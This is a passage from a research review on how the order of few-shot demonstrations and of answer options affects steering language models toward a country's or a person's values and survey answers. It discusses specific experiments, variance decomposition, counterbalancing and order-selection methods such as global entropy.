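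Their benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. In one set of examples, a user repeatedly prefers an AI system that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The test question swaps the pairing, and the model must predict whether the user would pick the system that avoids harm and writes informally or the one that is fair and writes formally. Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time and the surface feature 70%. No model followed the value as often as 50% of the time, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall.

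Adding examples barely changed the rate, which was 31% with the shortest prompts (about five examples) and 30% with both 20 and 40. Bayes' rule predicts this because the two explanations, that the user cares about avoiding harm and that the user likes formal language, fit every example equally well. Each example therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product is still 1 after forty examples. The result depends entirely on the probability the model assigned to each explanation before the examples.

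For the same reason, a surface answer is not necessarily a mistake, since some users might care more about the style. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore told the models explicitly to follow the deeper value, but the rate rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. But when the prompt stated which values the options embodied, the models matched values to choices accurately. As in Dierking and colleagues' experiment, the difficulty was largely in recognising the value.

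Results varied by value. They were 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism (concern for the welfare of all people), but keeping promises was well below the average. People who were told which value a user preferred predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, although their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to infer the value from examples.

A perfect coincidence across forty examples is a worst case, and in principle one example that separates the value from the surface feature would be enough to tell them apart. But short steering prompts can contain partial coincidences, and the order of the examples can make these more or less prominent. In the prompt for Japan, the chosen answer is the second option in the lines on family, work and freedom, and the first option in the lines on the press and politics, so no rule about position fits all five. If the press and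 politics lines were moved to the top, the second option would be the chosen answer in all three lines just before the open statement. A model that gives extra weight to recent examples might then learn to choose the second option. It would answer "freedom", which is correct for Japan, because of the option's position rather than Japanese values.

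## Experiments that reorder examples of values

Very few experiments have reordered examples meant to steer a model's values. The most direct is a one-paragraph robustness check in Choenni and Shutova's paper, which uses the World Values Survey. Other researchers have reordered related material, such as examples of offensive posts or a user's past film tags. Several newer experiments shuffle survey answers or personal judgments but don't measure the effect.

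### Steering towards a country's majority

Choenni and Shutova used 237 fill-in statements on topics such as religion, migration, corruption and trust. They first gave each statement to the model without examples and collected ten responses at the model's default settings, which leave some randomness in the answers. Collecting 20 made little difference. They classed a statement as misaligned if any of the ten responses differed from the target country's majority answer. Llama3-8B, tested in English against the majority answers of the United States, was misaligned on 117 of the 237 statements.

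For each of these questions, they added five demonstrations completed with American majority answers and collected ten new responses. If the share of majority answers rose at all, the question counted as improved. They compared four ways of choosing the demonstrations:

- at random from the whole survey
- at random from the same topic as the question
- by similarity of wording, from the same topic
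- by similarity of wording, from the whole survey

The similarity measure was chrF++, a score based on how many short runs of characters and words two sentences share. With this measure, a statement about the importance of family tends to be matched with demonstrations about the importance of friends.

The last method worked best. It improved 73% of the misaligned questions, left 9% unchanged and made 18% worse. Random selection did less well. When a question improved, the demonstrations usually removed 80% to 100% of its error. This is less impressive for questions that started with only one misaligned answer in ten, since correcting that answer removes all of the error.

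The same method improved answers to 70% of the misaligned questions for Mistral-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 65% for Command R and 51% for BLOOMz. Choenni and Shutova also tried 13 other languages, each paired with a country where people speak it, though not every model supported every language. Across all model and language pairs, the share of misaligned questions with improved answers ranged from 49% to 76%.

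They tested order only on Llama3-8B in English. They kept the demonstrations that the similarity rule had chosen but shuffled their order at random "for each draw". The share of improved questions was again 73%, and they concluded that the method is not very sensitive to order.

One of their prompts shows how order could have mattered. Its demonstrations are answers of no confidence in the press and the banks, complete confidence in the courts and the police, and finally no confidence in parliament. The model's answer for the government is then no confidence, which matches the American majority. Parliament is arguably the closest match to the government, so if the police had come last instead, a model that favours recent examples might have given the opposite answer.

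The model's explanation of this answer doesn't settle the matter. It wrongly grouped the press and parliament together as part of the executive branch. In a few other cases, the model's explanation for agreeing was that the earlier answers had agreed with their statements, so it can follow a surface pattern in the answers as well as their content.

### What an unchanged 73% can hide

Two orders that each improve 73 questions out of 100 need not improve the same 73. Each order fails to improve 27. If these are the same 27 questions, the two orders agree completely. If there is no overlap between them, only 46 questions improve under both orders, and the other 54 improve under one but not the other:

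```
improved under both orders, at least:  73 + 73 − 100 = 46
different outcomes, at most:           27 + 27       = 54
```

If the outcomes under the two orders were statistically independent, about 39 of every 100 questions would have different outcomes (2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.39). The true number is probably well below that, because some questions are easier to shift than others whatever the order. But the two percentages are compatible with any number from 0 to 54.

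The shuffling procedure could also have hidden an effect of order. A "draw" seems to mean one of the ten responses to a question, so those responses would have come from up to ten different orders. Suppose the model never gives the majority answer without examples, and with examples always gives it in half of the orders and never in the other half. Order then completely determines the answer, but the shuffled test would produce about five majority answers out of ten, up from zero, and the question would count as improved. The chance of getting no majority answers, and so of noticing a failure, is about one in a thousand.

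Random variation is a further problem, because the model's responses to a question can improve without any help from the examples. Suppose the model gives the majority answer to a question 90% of the time. There is a 65% chance that at least one of ten responses will differ, which makes the question misaligned. If the researchers then ran the same prompt again, still without examples, the responses would have a 53% chance of improving and an 18% chance of getting worse. If the model gives the majority answer 10% of the time, the chance of a spurious improvement is 34%. The large reductions in error suggest that many of the improvements were real. But spurious ones would appear at the same rate whatever the order of the examples, which makes two orders look more alike than they are.

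The test also leaves out the 120 questions on which the model already agreed with the majority every time. Some orders of the examples may have made it disagree on those questions, and this would not affect the 73%.

Still, the result is good evidence against a large average effect. With 117 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two orders is roughly 8 to 13 percentage points, depending on how many outcomes differ. The experiment could easily have detected an effect like the 39-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found on film reviews, but not the difference of about two points that is more typical of tasks with right answers.

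Order can also be expected to have a small effect in this setup because demonstrations with similar wording often express similar views. In another of the published prompts, the question is whether immigration increases the risk of terrorism, and all five demonstrations express a favourable view of immigration. Reordering them does not change that view. Order could matter more with randomly chosen demonstrations, or with a country whose answers are harder to reconcile, but Choenni and Shutova did not shuffle demonstrations in either case.

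### Newer experiments with survey answers

The closest newer test suggests the opposite. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted how individual people answered four large surveys, including the World Values Survey, from their demographic details and some of their other answers. To save computation, they put several questions in one prompt. They placed the easiest questions first, meaning those that most closely matched one of the person's known answers, and put the known answers in a corresponding order.

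On the World Values Survey, the full method was 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than asking one question at a time, for the three models in this part of the work. Accuracy fell when Li and colleagues put both the questions and the known answers in random order. It fell more when they grouped unrelated questions together, and less when they skipped a step that removes survey boilerplate from the questions.

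This suggests that a carefully chosen order can work better than a random one when steering a model towards a person's survey answers. However, the experiment changed the order of both the examples and the questions. Each prediction can influence the next, so we can't tell how much of the benefit, if any, came from the order of the examples rather than from starting with the easy questions.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, report that their results barely changed when they altered the examples in their prompts. They asked eight models, including GPT-5, to estimate how people would divide among the answers to 144 World Values Survey questions, then scored the estimates against real answers from 66 countries and regions. To test robustness, they cut the number of examples from five to three or changed the percentages in the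 examples. The countries' original scores correlated with their new scores at 0.978 to 0.997 for the first change and 0.974 to 0.998 for the second.

Neither change altered the order of the examples. The test's "order" condition shuffles the answer options instead. The examples served only to show the format, and the prompt told the model not to follow their percentages. High correlations therefore mostly show that the models followed that instruction.

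The scores can also correlate closely even if many individual estimates change. Without steering, the researchers compare a model's single set of estimates with every country, so a country with unusual opinions will score low and a typical one high under almost any prompt.

Liu and colleagues did use examples for steering elsewhere in the work. They told the model to answer as a member of a country and added five of that country's real answer distributions. A score of 1 means the model's distributions match the real ones exactly. For China, adding the examples raised the average score across the models from 0.836 to 0.860. For Germany, the average fell slightly, from 0.861 to 0.858, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.888 to 0.858. When the whole prompt was in German, though, adding the examples raised the average from 0.877 to 0.890. Each country had only one list of examples, so the experiment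 can't show whether a different order would have prevented the drop for Germany with the English prompt.

### Judging offensive posts

Whether a post is offensive depends partly on the reader's values. In one collection of tweets about Brexit, a group of Muslim immigrants and students and a group of Western researchers judged which tweets were hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants and students were the ones who found the tweet hateful. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) used this collection and four others to test how well models detect sexism, hate speech and offensive language. They did not steer the models towards either group, because the target was a single combined label for each post.

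They gave six models 20 labelled examples, ten offensive or hateful and ten harmless. One version of the prompt listed all the harmless examples first, and the other shuffled all 20 randomly, with one shuffle per collection. They did this for three ways of choosing the examples, which makes 90 comparisons between two orders of the same examples. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two labels so that the rarer label counts equally.

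| Models | Shuffled order better | Harmless first better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 or 8 billion | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 70 or 72 billion | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The median difference between the two orders was under two points on a 100-point scale, but the difference was more than five points in 14 of the 90 comparisons. A few of the published scores repeat exactly in different conditions, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single score.

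Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco conclude that the best order depends on a model's size. The smaller models' results fit this conclusion well. But there are only two models of each size, and all the comparisons for a collection share one shuffle, so the 25 wins in one row of the table are not 25 independent results. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco also suggest that the largest Llama model tends to do better with the shuffled order and the largest Qwen model with the other order. The scores hardly support this, since each of these two models did better with the shuffled order in seven of its 15 comparisons.

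One of the largest differences came from Llama3-8B, which scored 69.0 on a collection of political tweets when the harmless examples came first and 54.6 when the same examples were shuffled. It had scored 55.2 with no examples, so shuffling eliminated their benefit. Judging from the published scores, the model called about 53% of the tweets offensive in the first order and 76% in the second, when the correct figure was 33%. A recency effect would have led the model to call more tweets offensive in the first order, because all the offensive examples were next to the question. With a different set of examples, reordering changed the model's score on the same tweets by less than a point.

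### Personal tastes and first impressions

In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) reordered examples of individual users' behaviour. The tasks included predicting which tag a user would give a film, how they would rate a product and what headline they would write. The examples were the user's own earlier tags, ratings or headlines, with the most relevant placed first, last or in the middle.

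The differences were small. Accuracy on film tags was 60.6% with the most relevant examples first or last and 61.1% with them in the middle. The clearest difference was on headlines, where a score for word overlap with the user's real headline was 0.152 with the most relevant examples last and 0.161 with them first. Wu and colleagues conclude that examples near the start of the prompt have more influence, which is the opposite of a recency effect.

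This result may be weak evidence about current chat models. The model was Flan-T5-base, which has only 250 million weights and reads its prompt without a causal mask. The researchers had fine-tuned it for these tasks. They also limited the prompt to 512 tokens, and they note that long lists of examples often exceeded the limit, so some of the text was cut. If the end of the list was cut, putting the most relevant examples last would have removed the most useful ones.

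A recency effect does appear in a related test of judgment. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) had chatbots rate job candidates from 1 to 5, using descriptions that contained the same adjectives in different orders. Gemini gave the higher rating to the candidate with the negative adjectives first and the positive ones last in 59% of 200 pairs, and to the candidate with the positive adjectives first in 1.5%. ChatGPT (23% to 9.5%) and Claude (17.5% to 5%) leaned the same way but usually rated the two candidates equally. This isn't steering, because the model is judging the person described rather than imitating them, but it shows that order can affect an impression of a person even when the facts are identical.

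*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) also found a recency effect in how demonstrations influence a model's compliance with requests.

In these experiments, some models give more weight to the end of a list, while one gives more to the start. The results of the offensive-post experiment fit neither pattern.

### Shuffling without measuring

Some recent experiments treat order as a nuisance variable and randomise it. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), each simulated person answers 100 survey questions in a random order, and each prompt includes up to three of that person's earlier answers, drawn at random. As in Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's experiment, each person answers in only one order, so the results don't show how much that person's answers would have differed in another.

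He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, used a language model to simulate 32 people who had compared pairs of chatbot replies. They gave the model one, two, four or eight of a person's judgments, in some conditions with the person's reasons. With these examples, the model predicted that person's other judgments up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than without them. The researchers drew the examples once for each person and condition, and acknowledge that some of the variation due to the choice of examples may be unmeasured. Variation due to the order of the examples may also be unmeasured.

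*FSPO* (2025), a method for training models to adapt to a user's preferences, draws several sets of examples for each simulated user and averages the results. The average doesn't show how much the results vary between sets.

### An experiment that would settle the question

In a better test, researchers would put each set of examples in several orders, ask every test question with each order, and collect several responses to each resulting prompt. They could then estimate how much of the variation in the answers comes from the set of examples, their order, the question, and chance differences between responses to the same prompt.

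The figures below are invented. They give the probability that a model steered towards Japan answers "freedom" to the question about freedom and equality, for two sets of demonstrations in two orders.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 90% | 60% |
| Set B | 50% | 20% |

The average is 55%. If we score "freedom" as 1 and "equality" as 0, the variance of a single response is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, which splits into three parts:

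```
repeating the same prompt:   average of p(1 − p)   = 0.1850   (75%)
changing the order:          0.15²                 = 0.0225   ( 9%)
changing the set:            0.20²                 = 0.0400   (16%)

total = 0.2475
```

In this example, each order is 0.15 from its set's average, and each set is 0.20 from the overall average. Most of the variation is due to chance, and the choice of examples matters more than their order.

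Flip rates give the same information in a form that is easier to interpret, as long as the researchers also report the flip rate for plain repetition, or noise floor. If the probability of "freedom" is p₁ in one order and p₂ in another, the flip rate between them exceeds the noise floor by exactly the squared difference:

```
flip rate between two orders:   p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)
noise floor (average of both):  p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)
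difference:                     (p₁ − p₂)²
```

| What changes between two responses | Flip rate | Above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 0 points |
| The order | 46% | 9 points |
| The set | 53% | 16 points |

The 46% alone would greatly exaggerate the effect of order, but a small average difference in scores could hide it, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Researchers therefore need to separate the average effect of an order from its effects on particular questions, and Choenni and Shutova's test could detect only the average effect.

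To compare orders across sets of examples, researchers need a rule for what counts as the same order. Li and colleagues' *Order Matters*, for example, uses fixed reshufflings of a default list. Without such a rule, researchers can estimate the effect of order within each set and average the results. With five demonstrations, they could try all 120 orders for one or two sets. For longer lists, they would have to sample orders at random, as Schoch and Ji did for language tasks.

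The test should include every question, not just those the model first got wrong, to avoid spurious improvements and to catch orders that turn a right answer into a wrong one. It should also target at least one country whose majority answers differ from the model's usual ones, so that the examples have something to change. The answer options have to stay in the same order when the examples are reordered, or the experiment will mix the effect of option order with that of example order.

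Random orders show how much order matters but are an inefficient way to find out why, so some orders should test a specific explanation. For instance, the Japanese demonstration that ranks freedom below security could go first in half of the prompts and last in the other half. If the model chooses "equality" more often when that demonstration comes last, it is probably carrying over freedom's low rank from the nearest example. Recording the model's probability for each answer without examples would also show whether order matters most on questions where those probabilities are nearly even.

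An experiment with ten sets of examples, ten orders of each set, 100 questions and five responses to each prompt would require 50,000 responses for one model and one country. With open models, researchers can read the answer probabilities directly instead of collecting repeated responses, which reduces the total to 10,000 prompts. For commercial models, Li and colleagues, who developed SCBO, estimate that predicting 25 million World Values Survey answers one at a time would cost at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra and $58,552 with Claude Fable 5. At those rates, 50,000 short answers would cost about $22 and $117, so cost is unlikely to have held researchers back.

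## How survey-style tests of values depend on format and order

In most experiments on value steering, researchers give a model multiple-choice questions and compare its choices with those of a group of people. If the model's choices depend on how the options are listed, the test can falsely show a steering effect or miss a real one.

Suppose a test has ten questions with two options each, and the answer most Japanese respondents chose is listed second in seven of them. A model that always picks the first option agrees with the majority on three questions. A researcher then adds five demonstrations whose answers all happen to be listed second, and the model switches to always picking the second option. Agreement rises from 30% to 70%, although the model has learned nothing about Japan. If the researcher had reversed the options in the ten questions but not in the demonstrations, adding the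 demonstrations would have lowered agreement from 70% to 30%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested three models without post-training in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). In every set of opinion questions, the first option was the most probable answer at least 94.9% of the time.

Position bias can also mask a real effect of the demonstrations. If a model has no other leaning and the first position adds 4 to an option's log-odds, demonstrations that add 2 to the second option's log-odds won't change the model's answer.

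### Reversing the options

Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 play survey respondents described by their demographics, and measured how often the models changed their answers. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| What changed between two answers | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
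| Nothing: the noise floor (General Social Survey) | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Options reversed (General Social Survey) | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Options reversed (World Values Survey) | 14.3% | 22.6% |

On the General Social Survey, reversing the order of the answer options changed about nine times as many of Sonnet's answers as repeating the question did, and about four times as many of Haiku's. Presenting the same facts about the respondent in a sentence instead of a bulleted list changed about 9% of answers.

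The higher flip rates on the World Values Survey are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues give no noise floor for that survey, and 11 of its 16 questions use a ten-point scale, where a move from 7 to 6 counts as a flip just as a move from 10 to 1 does. The General Social Survey questions have only two to four options.

When the options were reversed, most of the answers Sonnet changed must have been ones it gave consistently in the original order. If every unstable answer were a coin toss, a noise floor of 1.1% would mean that only about 2% of its answers were unstable. A model can be nearly certain of one answer in one format and of a different answer in another, so repeating a prompt is a poor way to test whether the answer depends on the format.

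Reversing the order of the answer options changed about one in nine of Haiku's predictions of real respondents' answers on the General Social Survey, but its overall accuracy rose only from 58.7% to 60.6%.

Reversing the options also shifted the average answer in a smaller model, Phi-3-mini. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) asked the model World Values Survey questions and converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. The average moved by about 0.20, towards whichever end of the scale came last. With a liberal persona, it was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed one. With a conservative persona, it was 0.44 and 0.27. The order of the options therefore changed the average far more than the choice of persona did. This comparison somewhat understates the persona's effect, because liberals score higher than conservatives on some questions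 and lower on others, which partly cancels out in the average.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the model's small size may explain the strong effect. Their prompt may also have contributed. The sample answer it gives to show the required format is "4", the last option in the sample question. A model that copied the position of the sample answer would favour later options, which is the pattern they found. Repeating the test with "1" as the sample answer would show how much of the effect came from this example.

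### When the conclusion reverses too

Liu and colleagues found that option order changed the direction of one result. They trained three small open models on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, using only questions where the two groups' majority answers differed. They varied the first group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. They then calculated the percentage of answers matching the first group, counting only the model's answers that matched either group.

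In the original format, agreement with the first group rose with that group's share of the training answers, as expected. Liu and colleagues then reversed the options but kept the numbers in ascending order, so "1. Agree, 2. Disagree" became "1. Disagree, 2. Agree". After this change, agreement with the first group in most cases fell as its share of the training answers rose.

This can happen if a model learns an answer's number instead of its content. In the invented example below, a model has trained only on group 1's answers.

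| Statement | Group 1's answer | Number the model learned | Meaning of that number after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes should rise | agree | 1 | disagree |
| Immigration should fall | disagree | 2 | agree |
| Churches should have more influence | disagree | 2 | agree |

Group 2 holds the opposite view on all three statements, so after the reversal the model gives group 2's answer every time. A model trained on group 2's answers would switch to group 1's.

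| Group 1's share of the training answers | Agreement with group 1, original order | Agreement with group 1, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that training on a group's opinions turns a model against them.

Liu and colleagues also think the models learned to prefer certain option numbers, and another of their tests supports this. When they replaced the numbers with letters, the training mix influenced agreement less, and much less for most training methods. Rewording the question while keeping the numbers had a smaller effect than switching to letters.

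Option order also mattered in models without this special training. Liu and colleagues gave the standard post-trained versions of the three models the same questions in five formats. On average, answers in the reversed format differed from those in the other formats on 47% to 51% of questions. This is much higher than the roughly 10% that Chen and colleagues found, but Liu and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion weights and questions that divide Americans. Answers in the original format also differed from those in the others on 36% to 39% of questions, so much of the disagreement wasn't specific to reversal.

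The training experiment changed the models' weights, so it isn't direct evidence about few-shot steering. But a model could take the same shortcut when demonstrations end in option numbers. The prompt for Japan avoids this by using words as answers, although a model could still copy the position of the chosen option.

### Reading the answer

Researchers also have to decide how to get an answer out of the model. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods by having ten open models predict the political attitudes of American and German survey respondents. One method uses the probabilities the model gives to the first token of each option. Another makes the model write one of the listed options in a fixed format. A third lets the model answer freely, then asks the same model to sort that answer into one of the options.

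They used each method with four layouts, listing the options with or without letters and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well the answers agreed across layouts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | 1–3 billion weights | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Choice in a fixed format | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
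| Free text, then sorted | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

If a question has two equally common answers, a score of 0.76 means the model gives the same answer in two layouts 88% of the time, and a score of 0.27 means it does so 64% of the time.

In models with at least seven billion parameters, free text was the steadiest of the eight methods. A model that must start with an option's label may favour a particular letter or position. Free text lets it write an answer before matching that answer to an option. But choosing in a fixed format was almost as steady, so most of the improvement came from letting the model write an answer at all.

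In the smallest models, by contrast, free-text answers agreed less across layouts than first-token probabilities did. Free text gives a weak model more chances to stray from the question, and the sorting step adds another source of error. This step also presents the options again, so their order can affect the result even if it didn't influence the original text. However, Ahnert and colleagues excluded results with more than 10% invalid answers. First-token methods were especially prone to invalid answers, so their remaining results may be unusually good.

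We can't infer much about ordinary conversation from either result, because the prompts described the model as a political scientist predicting someone's survey response, which is quite different from advising a user. A model's advice could be steadier than its survey answers because there are no options to reorder, or less steady because small changes in wording could lead it to discuss different considerations.

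Even when a model answers consistently, a test that forces a choice may measure a view that the model wouldn't express if it could answer freely. Ahnert and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's most probable first token often doesn't match the answer it goes on to write, and that instructions such as "take a clear stance" can change which option it chooses.

Asking a model for a probability for every option can also distort results, because many of its responses may be invalid. When Chen and colleagues used this method on the World Values Survey, Haiku's accuracy appeared to rise from 17% to 27%, but the higher figure excluded the 40% of responses that were invalid. Counting those as wrong reduces it to 16%.

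### The order of the questions

Question order can change people's answers too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) uses a 1997 poll in which Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first.

| Share who said yes | Asked first | Asked second |
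|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each was asked about first and only 3 when each was asked about second. A model that simulated this poll accurately would have to reproduce both gaps, so not every question-order effect is a fault.

The share of people who said yes to one question and no to the other was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. This pattern, called the QQ equality, held closely across 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys. Researchers can use it to check whether a model's order effects resemble people's.

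Passing the check wouldn't show that a model reaches its answers as people do, because Kang proves that simply repeating earlier answers can also pass it. Suppose that respondents repeat their first answer 40% of the time and otherwise answer the second question independently. Gore's rating after Clinton would then be 0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 61%, and Clinton's after Gore would be about 57%. Both are close to the poll results. The share giving different answers to the two questions would be the same in both orders, as the equality requires, but it would be 30%, compared with 22% in the poll.

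When Kang tried the check on Qwen3-4B, the model's answers were too extreme for the check to be informative. They were nearly certain in 17 of 18 pairs of questions when the model answered directly, and in 7 of 8 when it answered as a survey respondent. A 57% result in a national poll reflects disagreement among people, but a model that gives one answer a probability of almost 100% has no such spread, and its answer tends either to stay the same in the other order or to flip completely. Changing which label stood for "yes" also changed several results. This was a small pilot with one model, but it is a reason not to treat a model's answer probabilities as the opinions of a population.

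Order effects in people are also weak grounds for dismissing the effects of option order in models. Williams and colleagues note that option order usually has only a modest effect in human surveys. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which models lacked human biases, such as a tendency to agree, but reacted to changes in wording that make no difference to people.

### What counterbalancing removes

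Counterbalancing means asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the results. Williams and colleagues did this in their main experiment by reversing the options for half of the 500 responses to each question. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, also presents the options to the models in both orders.

Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "freedom" would be 1 (a probability of 73%) if position had no effect, and that listing an option second adds 2 to its log-odds relative to the other option.

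```
"freedom" second:   1 + 2 =  3   →  95%
"freedom" first:    1 − 2 = −1   →  27%

average of the log-odds:        1   →  73%
average of the probabilities:          61%
```

Averaging the log-odds across both orders recovers the model's leaning exactly if position always adds the same amount to them. Averaging the probabilities, or counting answers, removes the advantage of either position but pulls the result towards 50%. If a model always picks the second option, the average is exactly 50%, whatever the question.

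*Probable but Not Valid* reports that adjusting for the order and labels of the options moves language models' survey answers towards an even spread. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl describe a 2024 test of 43 models on questions from the American Community Survey, in which the models' answers were more evenly spread than people's. An even spread after counterbalancing could therefore mean that the model represents a divided population, or that its answers didn't depend on the content of the question. Reporting the results for each order separately would distinguish these possibilities.

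For the model that learned option numbers, counterbalancing would give 50% agreement with group 1 at every training mix. This result is correct because the model learned nothing about the group's opinions that would apply in a different format.

Reversing the options is less effective when there are more than two. On a five-point scale, the middle option stays in the middle, so a preference for that position remains. Rotating the list through five versions would put every option in every position once, whereas trying every order would take 120 versions. *Stance Drift* (2026) calls trying all orders impractical and keeps the usual survey order, from positive to negative, because people normally see the options that way. Reversing that order changed its main summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584. This choice makes sense if the model responds to the order as people do, but the evidence on human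 and model biases gives little reason to assume that.

Counterbalancing also does nothing about other features of the prompt, such as the wording of the persona, and it doesn't make individual answers stable.

### Option order inside the demonstrations

When demonstrations change places, the last chosen answer can move from the first option to the second, even if every option list stays fixed.

A researcher can separate the effect of that position from the effect of the value shown last by running each order of the demonstrations again with the options inside them reversed. The invented figures below are for a prompt with only two of the Japanese demonstrations, the one on the press and the one on freedom and security. The open question lists "freedom" second.

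| Last demonstration | Position of its answer | Chance of "freedom" |
|---|---|---|
| Press | first | 50% |
| Freedom or security | second | 60% |
| Press | second | 70% |
| Freedom or security | first | 40% |

An ordinary reordering experiment would include only the first two rows, and would suggest that putting the demonstration that ranks freedom below security last makes the model 10 points more likely to choose freedom. But across all four rows, putting that demonstration last lowers the chance of "freedom" by 10 points on average, while ending with a demonstration whose answer is in second position raises it by 20. In the first two rows, the larger position effect reverses the apparent direction of the value effect.

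Asking the open question with its options in both orders would cancel much of the copying, because the second option would be "freedom" in one version and "equality" in the other. The options in five demonstrations can be arranged in 32 ways, so drawing an arrangement at random for each prompt and recording it would be more practical than testing them all. The researcher could then estimate how much of an apparent order effect comes from the position of the last answer.

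## Remedies that change the prompt or average over orders

The most direct response to order sensitivity is to look for an order that works well. Lu and colleagues wanted to do this without additional labelled data, because someone writing a four-example prompt often has only those four examples.

They had the model write its own test questions. They used each of the 24 orders of four examples as a prompt, let the model continue the list with new examples, and pooled the results into a "probing set". They threw away the labels the model had written, since these could be wrong. Then they had the model label the whole probing set under each order and calculated how evenly it used the labels:

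```
global entropy of an order = − sum over labels of p × log2(p)

where p = share of the probing set that gets the label
```

With two labels, the entropy is 1 bit if the model uses each label half the time and 0 if it always uses the same one. Bad orders usually lead the model to give nearly every input the same label, so a high entropy suggests that an order avoids this failure.

Lu and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring orders out of 24, which raised accuracy over eleven labelling tasks by an average of 13% in relative terms. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 81.8% for the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and stayed at 93.9% for the largest GPT-3. The four orders that were actually best would have given the GPT-2 model 86.1%. Choosing orders by a second score, local entropy, gave a gain of 9.6%. Local entropy is the model's uncertainty about each input, averaged over the probing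 set.

Later tests found smaller gains. *Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) compared Lu and colleagues' method with its own on five tasks. Lu and colleagues' method added an average of 0.5 points for Llama-2-7B and 4.8 for Llama-2-13B. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) found that global entropy added about one point for Llama-3.1-8B and nothing for Qwen2.5-7B. However, *PLR* describes the score as favouring orders that make the model consistently confident. Lu and colleagues' formula doesn't measure that, so this may not be a fair test.

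### Why balanced answers can be the wrong goal

Suppose a persona should agree with 90% of the statements in the probing set, and a developer compares four orders of its examples.

| Order | Statements the model agrees with | Global entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| B | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| C | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| D | 10% | 0.47 bits |

A rule that selects for 1 bit picks order C, although order A has the right share. Orders A and D also get the same score, even though D makes the model reject almost everything the persona believes.

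This could easily happen because the model writes the probing set. If every demonstration is a statement that the persona agrees with, as in Choi and Li's most accurate prompts, the model will probably write more statements of that kind, and the right answer will nearly always be "yes". Global entropy makes more sense if the statements are evenly split, as they are in Choi and Li's test set. Local entropy is a poor fit for most personas because it is highest when the model is undecided about every statement, which is also when reordering the examples is most likely to change its answers.

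A developer who knows the right share can look for the order that comes closest to it. One version of PDO, another method in Batorski and Swoboda's comparison, uses a known distribution of labels, and it beat a fixed order by 1.0 to 2.8 points on average. Survey results could supply the share for a country, but a model can match that share and still get individual answers wrong. For example, if the right share is 90%, the model can agree with 90% of the statements but reject the wrong 10%.

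Global entropy could be more useful for detecting position bias. In the prompt for Japan, each statement has its own pair of answers. If the developer randomises which answer comes first, a model that answers by content should choose the first option about half the time. Low entropy over positions would then suggest position bias, whatever the country's values are.

### Searching with an answer key

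A developer who has labelled questions can try many orders and keep the most accurate one. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on 1,000 labelled questions and tested the most accurate one on 500 others. On labelling tasks, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy. On tasks where the model writes out an answer, it took 64 to 100 orders to reach 95%. Using more than about 250 labelled questions made little difference.

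These percentages overstate the benefit of choosing a good order. If the best order scores 75% and an average one scores 70%, an order picked at random already achieves 93% of the best accuracy on average. Reaching 98% would mean scoring 73.5%, a gain of 3.5 of the possible 5 points, or 70%.

This kind of search is feasible for a country, because Choenni and Shutova's 237 survey statements are nearly as many as the 250 questions Li and colleagues needed. However, a developer would have to hold back some of the statements for testing.

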